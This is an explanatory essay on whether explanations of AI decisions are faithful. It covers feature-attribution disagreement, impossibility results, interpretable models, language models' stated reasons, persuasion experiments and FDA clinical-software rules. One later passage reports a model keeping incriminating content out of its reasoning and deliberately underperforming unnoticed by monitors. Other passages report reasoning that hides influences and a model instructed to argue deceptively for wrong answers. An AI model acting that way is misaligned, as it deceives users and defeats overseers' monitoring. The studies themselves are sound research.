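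For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for a number of cases. In the news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more features or the model was more complex. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

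Some of the higher agreement figures are less reassuring than they seem. For the defendants, the researchers compared the top five features out of seven. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, even for lists drawn at random.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and data scientists each looked at five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. When they thought the two explanations differed, they said which one they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the Gradient × Input method in 7.0% of those that involved it. In 33% of cases, they chose a method because it had better theory behind it or was more recent. In 32%, they chose it because its explanation matched their intuition, and in 23%, because they considered LIME or SHAP better for data in tables.

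Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may be the less faithful one.

The paper also reports that 12 of 14 people (86%) described using arbitrary rules of thumb or having no way to resolve disagreements between explanations in their daily work. Seven had rules of their own, five had no answer, and the other two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

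### Why the reasons differ

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as the two tests show. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline and alter the inputs in the same way. Otherwise they compute different quantities, and agreement would be surprising. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to features that act jointly, like the two tests, and to correlated features. It then looks for groups of similar cases in which the methods agree.

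*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree about it. That would spare people some confusion, but two methods can agree and still mislead people about the model's reasons.

The reasons can also change when the predictions don't. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions could have very different attributions, especially if the models were of different types. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) found that in 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining a model from a different random start could change which feature ranked as more important. This happens when two features carry much the same information, as income and the ratio of debt to income do for a lender. One version of the model may rely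 on income and the next on the ratio, and SHAP can describe each version correctly. A loan officer who reads that income was the main reason has therefore learned about this version of the model, but perhaps little about what makes borrowers repay.

### What the impossibility result proves

A person who reads that blood pressure counted in favour of treatment A may assume that higher blood pressure would have strengthened the case for A. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) proves that this assumption can be no better than a guess.

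A model with a single input shows why. Suppose it gives A a score of 0.7 for a patient with a blood pressure of 150, and its average score over all patients is 0.5. The attributions have to add up to the difference, so blood pressure, the only input, gets +0.2. But the score might keep rising with blood pressure, or it might peak at 140 and be falling by 150. Both curves can pass through 0.7 at 150 and have an average of 0.5. If the doctor suspects that the true reading was 145, she can't tell from the +0.2 whether correcting it would raise or lower the score.

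The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every attribution method with two properties that SHAP and a gradient method called Integrated Gradients both have:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model merely adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would have had alone.

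Any attribution is compatible with any behaviour of the model on patients similar to this one, so someone who sees only the attribution has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing when predicting how the output would respond to a change in an input.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the person is asking about, as an average over all patients normally does. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but a weighted sum like the one in the supplier example isn't, and its attributions do show the direction correctly.

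The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about real models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attributions could predict whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and two simple gradient methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets.

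They propose running the model again. In one example with ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a watermark that affects the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The doctor who doubts the blood pressure reading needs far fewer runs, because she can enter 145 and read the new score.

SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the theorem as a proof that the two properties can't coexist. But having both does not make an attribution useful for predicting what the model will do.

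*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the result. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. It proves that counterfactual explanations fail this test if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP fails it for decision trees, but it also gives conditions under which methods pass. This seems a harsh standard for someone with one decision to make, because a counterfactual that reveals little about the model as a whole can still show a doctor which result to check.

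*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead. For the either-test rule, deleting both tests together changes the recommendation, so the pair gets 1, which is much closer to what a doctor would want to know than a 0 for each test.

### Reasons for A that also favour B

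Most attributions explain the score of the recommended option. Suppose a model scores two treatments, and an attribution method divides up both scores against the same baseline. The numbers are invented:

| Fact about the patient | Effect on A's score | Effect on B's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe infection | +3.0 | +3.2 | −0.2 |
| Age over 70 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Weak kidneys | +0.2 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
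| Total | +3.7 | +3.0 | +0.7 |

An explanation of A's score would list the infection first, although the infection slightly favours B. The weak kidneys, which are the only reason A wins, would be listed last or left out. A doctor who knows that the kidney result is out of date would then have no reason to say so.

The difference column solves this problem. For Shapley values, subtracting one option's attributions from the other's gives the same answer as explaining the gap between the scores directly. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides the gap between two image labels among visual concepts, because a concept can support one label, count against the other, or both. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* keeps only the part of the network's internal representation that affects the choice between two labels. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*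 (2022) adapts three existing methods to explain why a language model produced one output instead of another.

Heat maps are particularly prone to showing the same evidence for different answers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) prints two maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky. The map of the evidence for "husky" looks almost identical to the map of the evidence for "flute". She complains that researchers usually print only the map for the correct label, so readers never notice the similarity.

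A developer can also explain the probability of the recommended option instead of its raw score. The probability depends on the scores of all the alternatives, so *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) treats the explanation as a weighted comparison with all of them. This helps a doctor who has no particular alternative in mind, but it can obscure the comparison with the one she asked about. Counterfactual search has a similar problem when a model recommends treatment A over B and C. The smallest input change that stops the model from recommending A may make it recommend C, so a doctor who asks about B needs a search for the smallest change that makes the model recommend B.

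### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin (2019) argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person deciding can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation that closely matches a program's outputs can still use different facts than the program does. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the formula could predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never used race directly.

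Her alternative is a model simple enough to read. One algorithm produced this one from data on defendants in Florida:

1. Predict an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest for someone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences.
4. Predict no arrest for everyone else.

According to Rudin, the rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A judge can see at once that the rules ignore how serious the current crime is, and can consider that separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

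She expects such models to exist in many fields. When many models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require companies to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task.

One objection to using readable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP partly because the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex even for experts to interpret. Rudin disputes the loss of accuracy, mainly for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. When she helped predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and interpreting the results helped her team correct the data. She had never found a high-stakes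 problem that needed a black box, but that is one researcher's experience. An advantage of her milder proposal is that it would test, for each product, whether a readable model is less accurate.

Images and text are harder, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and names the bird by adding up the similarities. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on.

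For text, Guide Labs has built Steerling-8B, a language model that passes much of its computation through more than 33,000 named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own figures, and the model is small, but the results weaken the claim that only opaque models can handle language. However, nobody can read 33,000 concepts in advance the way a judge can read four rules, and part of each output comes from a component without named concepts.

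The best defence of approximate explanations is that they have other uses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME as an aid to choosing between models and fixing bad ones, as well as to deciding whether to trust a prediction. Even Rudin concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed an X-ray network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues' results suggest that she is too confident, since SHAP often failed to detect which inputs mattered. Still, an engineer can test a misleading explanation on a thousand other images, which a doctor with one patient usually can't do.

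### Who benefits from the choice of method

The company or hospital that deploys a system usually also chooses how to explain it. Suppose the company behind the treatment software also sells the first of the two tests. The company could use Shapley values, which would credit the test with half of the recommendation. A hospital manager who wants to stop paying for the test could use deletion, which would give it no credit, and neither of them would have to say anything false.

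*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that when the provider and recipient of an explanation have conflicting interests, the provider can devise explanations that nobody can contest, because a model's output has no single true explanation. Rudin writes that companies profit from keeping models secret and complicated, while somebody else usually suffers when a prediction is wrong.

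Outsiders also have difficulty checking explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who can collect only a model's decisions and the accompanying explanations. When the model uses many inputs, these auditors may need an impractically large number of cases to find out whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. A user who sees only her own case cannot rule out that the provider made up the explanation.

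Letting users adjust an explanation's settings may not help them much. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, gave 64 non-experts counterfactual explanations of a model. Those who could change the importance of each feature or exclude some features understood the model no better than those with fixed settings, and found the task more demanding and frustrating. The participants had no decision to make, though, so a doctor with a specific doubt might make better use of such controls.

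A hospital could instead require the vendor to commit to an explanation method and a baseline before anyone sees the results, and to let doctors rerun the model with changed inputs. A doctor who doubts the first test could then enter its result as negative and see whether the model still recommends A.

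## Language models that say why they rejected an option

A buyer who uses a chatbot to choose between suppliers can ask it why it rejected supplier C, so she does not need a separate explanation method. It might answer that C's file mentions no certificate. This answer is short, addresses the option she asked about, and gives a fact she can look up. But the missing certificate may not have affected the model's choice.

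A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text it has so far. When the buyer asks for a recommendation, the model predicts an answer from her question and the suppliers' files. When she asks about C, it predicts another answer from the files, its earlier answer and her new question. This second answer may draw on whatever produced the recommendation, but nothing in the process ensures that it describes how the model reached that recommendation. Unlike MYCIN, the model keeps no readable record of how it chose, so it may simply write the sort of reason people give for rejecting a supplier.

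Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought, but this order doesn't guarantee that the reasoning produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and has the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same even after the earliest cuts, the model had probably reached it before writing the rest. The paper adds that reasons written after a conclusion can still be faithful, so timing alone is weak evidence of whether the reasoning is faithful.

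### Supplying the fact that the model called missing

If a model rejects an option because the option's description lacks a fact, an experimenter can add that fact and see whether the choice changes. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using small open models and questions from the 2WikiMultihopQA dataset.

In one example, the question was whether the director of *The Hole* (1960) or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. The test went as follows:

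1. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, read short profiles of six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, because that film's profile did not mention the director's death.
2. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall* saying that its director died in 2010, and asked the question again from scratch.
3. In a separate run, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead.
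4. Two more runs put the same two sentences into the profile of a third film, which the model had never mentioned.
5. A last run changed nothing, to confirm that the model would repeat its original choice.

Only the date of death changed the answer. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence as its reason. Rastogi had copied that sentence from another film's profile and changed the title, so it was false, but the model's only stated objection had been that the profile gave no date.

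So the stated reason did affect the choice in this case, although it was a bad reason. The question was about a film from 1960, and *The Hole in the Wall* came out in 1921. The model should have rejected that film whether or not its profile mentioned the director's death.

In about 32% of the cases where a model named a specific fact as missing, the profile already contained it before Rastogi edited anything. When Rastogi asked for a reason, the share of items in which models explained what a rejected option lacked rose from 20.8% to 72.5%, but their accuracy stayed at about 68%.

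The main experiment used only true complaints. This table shows the results of the largest run. In each pair, the first figure is the number of items in which only the first edit made the model switch to the edited option, and the second is the number in which only the second edit did.

| Edits compared | First three models, four options | Three other models, four options | First three models, six options |
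|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact or irrelevant text, both at the rejected option | 25 to 7 (significant) | 10 to 6 | 32 to 15 |
| Named fact or irrelevant text, both at the third option | 17 to 6 | 13 to 4 | 22 to 5 (significant) |
| Named fact at the rejected option or at the third option | 34 to 18 | 15 to 18 | 51 to 25 (significant) |
| Irrelevant text at the rejected option or at the third option | 19 to 9 | 11 to 9 | 36 to 9 (significant) |

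"Significant" here means significant after correction for all twelve tests, since a few of twelve will often look strong by chance. In the first part of the run, the named fact affected the choice more than irrelevant text did (odds ratio 25/7 = 3.57, corrected p = 0.021).

That ratio makes the effect sound larger than it is. The named fact beat irrelevant text by 18 of about 380 items, or slightly less than 5%. On questions that compared dates, which made up nearly half of all the items, models switched to the rejected option only about one time in ten after Rastogi supplied the missing date. Usually, then, a model chose the same option even after receiving the fact it had cited as missing. The missing fact may still have been one of several obstacles, as with MYCIN's rule for streptococcus.

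The result did not replicate in the three other models. Those tests used fewer items, so they could have missed a real effect. All three also belong to the Qwen family or derive from it.

Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect at the third option. If a model really prefers films whose profiles give a date of death, adding one should help any film that lacks it, including one the model never mentioned. With four options, the effect was not significant after correction (p = 0.24). With six options, it was significant, but the result depended on one model, Mistral.

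The strongest result concerned irrelevant text, not the stated reasons. With six options, adding such text to the rejected option's profile changed the choice far more often than adding the same text to the third option's (36 to 9, corrected p = 0.0008). This may be because the option a model names as rejected is usually its second choice. Before any edit, the models gave it about twice the probability of the third option, so a smaller disturbance could switch the choice to it. Rastogi tried to check this by comparing options that started with similar probabilities, but too few items remained to settle the question, and nearly all came from one model.

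The irrelevant sentences were also often nonsense. The one in the film example described *The Hole in the Wall* as the 39th season of the Chilean second division. A model might respond more to a sensible sentence about a director than to a nonsensical one, whatever reason it had given earlier. Among the one-third of items whose two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant, even without correction.

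One independent researcher tested small models on one dataset, using mostly four kinds of fact (birth dates, death dates, parents and directors), so the study provides little evidence of how a large commercial chatbot would behave. The paper is unusually open about its mistakes. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, an early version of the scoring software recorded the option that a model had just rejected as its choice. That version would have produced six significant results instead of four.

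People's reasons can fail a similar test. Rastogi cites an experiment in which researchers handed people a photograph of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the others gave reasons for choosing that face.

### Asking a model how much each criterion counted

The buyer could also ask the chatbot for its weights. Researchers can check the answer only if they know the real weights, so in *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to use weights that the researchers had picked at random.

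The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights.

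The models then made new choices, and the researchers used these to work out the weights the models were actually using. These weights matched the intended ones closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighted each attribute.

The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions of the models without the training could not guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the reports did not come from common sense about what people want in a flat. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

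The result most relevant to the buyer comes from a third experiment, which tested preferences that nobody had trained into the models. The correlations were 0.46 and 0.40 before the models were trained in reporting, and 0.71 and 0.70 afterwards. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.46 means that the model would rank two attributes in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.71 would raise this to about 75%. For people reporting their own weights, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of is about 0.80.

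These results are encouraging because they show that a model's account of its choices can contain real information, and that training can make the account more informative. They don't show how the models produced these accounts. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may also have taught it to describe itself as preferring them, without it ever inspecting its own workings. The study also tested only general weights for numerical attributes, while a buyer usually wants to know why the model rejected one particular supplier.

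A buyer can compare the reported weights with the recommendation. If the chatbot recommends B but reports weights of 0.5 for price, 0.3 for delivery and 0.2 for reliability, its recommendation is inconsistent with those weights, which put A ahead. A match would show much less. A beats B at any price weight below about 0.52, so a chatbot that recommends A could report almost any of those weights and still seem consistent.

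### What written reasoning leaves out

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report an influence when asked about it. Most studies of written reasoning have tested whether models mention an influence without being asked.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this kind. Rastogi summarises it as showing that a model's reasoning can omit something that steered its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to add text to the prompt that suggests a particular answer. The added text changed the models' answers, but their reasoning never mentioned it. A buyer could do this by accident if she wrote "I expect it will be A again" above the suppliers' files. The chatbot might then pick A and cite only delivery times.

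Researchers later turned to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Plunkett and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 study of these models, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as evidence that such reasoning does not always reflect what guided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models of the time for the same problem without planting hints. It suggests that they often favoured an answer because of the form of the question, then wrote reasoning to justify it.

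Other researchers are less pessimistic. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. That is reasonable if faithfulness means that the written steps contributed to the answer, but the buyer would still want to know that her remark had changed the choice. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier tests, stresses that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. In one study it mentions, reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study tested only one kind of hint.

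*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures something closer to what a user needs. One model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model reads the explanation and predicts what the first would answer about a slightly different patient. For every model tested, the explanations improved the predictions. This is compatible with Rastogi's results, because explanations can be informative on average and still name the wrong reason in many cases. The result also leaves open whether a person would predict as well as the second model. Rastogi cites an earlier study in which explanations gave human predictors little help, and a later one that contradicted it.

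Written reasoning may become less informative as models change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Gizmodo quotes a stronger phrase from OpenAI's documentation, "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing.

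OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The findings show that a capable model can keep an influence out of its reasoning, so a factor may have affected a recommendation even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. They don't show that Astra hides its reasons when someone asks it to compare suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending its design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

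Most users don't see a model's full reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show them a summary of it, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested how these texts affect readers. They gave 125 people eight hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer, and asked whether each answer was right. Half were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems.

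| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided reasons persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw no reasons, and accepted right answers more often. One-sided reasons raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 100 wrong answers that group judged. The advantage of seeing both sides could also be due to chance.

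In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided reasons helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided reasons afterwards. Participants therefore felt they understood R1's thinking from text that V3 had made up, which is a clear case of an explanation being plausible without being faithful.

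A larger experiment used easier judgments. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

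None of the explanations made people significantly more or less accurate. The neutral explanation, produced by an ordinary request for reasons, made people follow the AI significantly more often, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People followed the AI somewhat less often with the extreme version, which was written to be more persuasive, than with the neutral one.

Conversation can be more persuasive than a written paragraph. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned answers to questions about physics, probability and logic, and allowed it to make things up. In one experiment with 420 students, the last question was one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The model argued for a wrong answer in a chat of up to five minutes,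 and 42% of students switched to it. When the screen showed only a one-line hint with the wrong answer, 17% switched.

Students learned to distrust a model that gave bad advice only if they found out it had been wrong. Each student had discussed four questions with the model before the last one, and it had argued for either the right answer on all four or the wrong answer on all four.

| After each question, students | Switched after four right answers from the model | Switched after four wrong answers |
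|---|---|---|
| learned the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| learned nothing | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant. A buyer is usually in the same position as the students in that row, because she may learn only months later that A delivers late, and she never learns how B would have performed.

The 42% figure does not estimate how often people accept mistakes from an ordinary chatbot, which has no instruction to mislead. The students also could not look anything up, and their chats typically lasted only a minute or two. Still, they gave up right answers they had felt sure of, rather than choosing between unfamiliar options.

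Other studies support this. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people reasoning that contained errors and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. People who agreed and trusted more also noticed fewer of the errors. A buyer who already leans towards A is therefore least likely to examine the reasons for rejecting C when she most needs to.

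Sources seem to help more than explanations. Palod and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that both explanations and sources could make people less willing to ask a follow-up question.

### Looking up the fact, then changing it

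When a chatbot says it rejected C because C's file mentions no certificate, the buyer should first check the file. This takes a minute, and Rastogi's figure of 32% suggests that it is often worth the time, at least with small models. If the certificate is there, the stated reason is false and C is worth reconsidering.

If the certificate really is missing, she can test whether it affected the choice:

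1. She asks for a recommendation ten times, each time in a new conversation with the same files, and counts how often the chatbot picks C. She needs several attempts because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Rastogi avoided this by using a setting that makes a model repeat itself exactly.
2. She adds a sentence to C's file saying that C holds the certificate, and asks ten more times.
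3. She replaces it with a sensible but irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about C moving its head office, and asks another ten times.

If the chatbot picks C once with the original file, twice with the sentence about the head office and eight times with the certificate, the certificate clearly matters. If the counts are instead one, seven and eight, almost any addition to C's file changes the choice, and the stated reason explains little. If the chatbot never picks C more than once or twice, it is rejecting C for some other reason, and she should ask what C would still lack if it had the certificate.

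The conversations need to be new because the old one contains the chatbot's complaint about the certificate, and the chatbot may switch to C just to be consistent with that complaint or to agree with her. Few buyers will hold thirty conversations about one supplier, but purchasing software could run them automatically and print the three counts beside the reason.

Some reasons can't be checked in these ways. If the chatbot writes that C "seems less established", there may be no single fact to look up or change. If it writes that price matters most, she can change her instructions instead, for example to give delivery more weight, and see whether the recommendation changes accordingly.

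Whether the buyer needs both checks depends on how much she will use the chatbot. If C has no certificate and the rules require one, she has a good reason to reject C, even if the chatbot actually rejected it because it came last in the list. For one purchase, looking up the fact and the rule may be enough. If she plans to use the chatbot for the next hundred purchases, she also needs to know what drives its choices, because a model that always rejects the last supplier listed will eventually reject the best one and give an equally sensible reason.

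## The US rule that medical software should list options

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats much medical software as a medical device and can require companies to get clearance or approval before they sell it. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a device. Software sold to doctors qualifies only if they can check the reasons for its recommendations.

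### Four criteria for avoiding regulation

To qualify for the exemption, software has to meet all four of the criteria that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) takes from the statute. In plainer words, they are:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
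2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

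The first criterion excludes several tools from the earlier experiments, including the models that read chest X-rays and the software that estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a video. Even a ranked list of diagnoses doesn't qualify if the software derives it from an image. A program that recommends antidepressants from a patient's records could qualify, but not if it makes the recommendation to the patient, because the third criterion covers only health professionals.

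The fourth criterion matters most to the person deciding. Congress in effect accepted a doctor's own review as a substitute for FDA's. That is risky, since explanations did little to help clinicians catch wrong advice in the experiments that tested this. Relying on the doctor's review is easier to defend if "the basis" means a guideline or study the doctor can read, rather than a list of facts that influenced a model.

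FDA adds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device even if its explanation is good.

### Why FDA preferred a list

FDA interpreted the third criterion narrowly in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The consultancy Innolitics transcribed the guidance in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022). Software could meet the criterion by giving a doctor a list of options, ranked or unranked, but failed if it gave "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". For a patient with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat, a ranked list of treatments was acceptable but a single treatment was not. FDA also counted a risk score as a specific output, so a program that only printed a patient's probability of having a disease failed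 too.

FDA's main reason was automation bias, which it defined as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". The bias can lead to two kinds of error. A doctor may follow wrong advice, for example by prescribing a recommended drug that the patient is allergic to. She may also fail to act because the software didn't prompt her, for example by overlooking the allergy when no warning appears. Researchers who measure overreliance usually count only the first kind.

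In 2022, the FDA wrote that automation bias may be more likely when software offers one solution instead of a list, because users are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. It expected time pressure to make this worse.

FDA needed evidence that listing options reduces automation bias, and there is still very little. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians chose worse drugs when the top recommendation was wrong, even though four reasonable alternatives were listed below it. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004, published by an aeronautics institute before smartphones became common. The paper's age is a lesser problem, since many newer experiments have also found that people follow bad advice from computers.

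### Adding options that nobody should choose

*What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports that critics said FDA's reading forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" into software even where guidelines pointed to a single best treatment. Senator Bill Cassidy, one of the critics, accused FDA of adding limits that are not in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that FDA relied heavily on the plural "recommendations" in the statute, which many people thought went beyond what Congress intended. Danzis and Dworkin work at Covington, a law firm whose medical device group Danzis leads, so their clients benefit from a looser rule.

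The argument from the plural "recommendations" seems weak, because a program that recommends one drug for each of a thousand patients has provided a thousand recommendations.

The objection about artificial choices is also reasonable. Suppose guidelines support only one drug for a patient's infection, and a developer adds two that they advise against in order to qualify for the exemption. A hurried doctor might pick one of those two, or she might learn that the lower entries are padding and stop reading them even when they matter. FDA allowed developers to rank the options, which makes her less likely to pick a bad one. But padding could also give her a false sense of choice, as random alternatives seemed to do in the exercise study.

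Padding the list does harm mainly because it presents bad options as acceptable. Listing the same two drugs would be useful if the screen labelled them as rejected and gave the reasons. FDA could have answered its critics by accepting a single recommendation, provided the software also showed the serious alternatives and why it had rejected them.

### The exception for a single recommendation

FDA chose a different solution in new guidance, which it issued on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. It reissued the guidance with a small correction on 29 January, and still listed the January version as final in September 2026.

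The new policy applies if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria. In that case, FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", which means that it does not plan to enforce the requirements for medical devices. It gives several examples, each with a similar program that it would still regulate. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explained which criterion the second program fails:

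| FDA does not plan to enforce the requirements | FDA would still regulate | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections | 1 |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one type of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency | 4 |
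| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulation problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | 4 |

The programs in the first column are still legally devices. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that FDA still thinks a single output fails the third criterion and has only chosen not to act on it. Cooley goes further than the guidance by telling readers that such software can count as "non-device". The distinction makes little difference to a doctor today, but a company that builds a product around the exception could lose the exception if FDA changes its mind.

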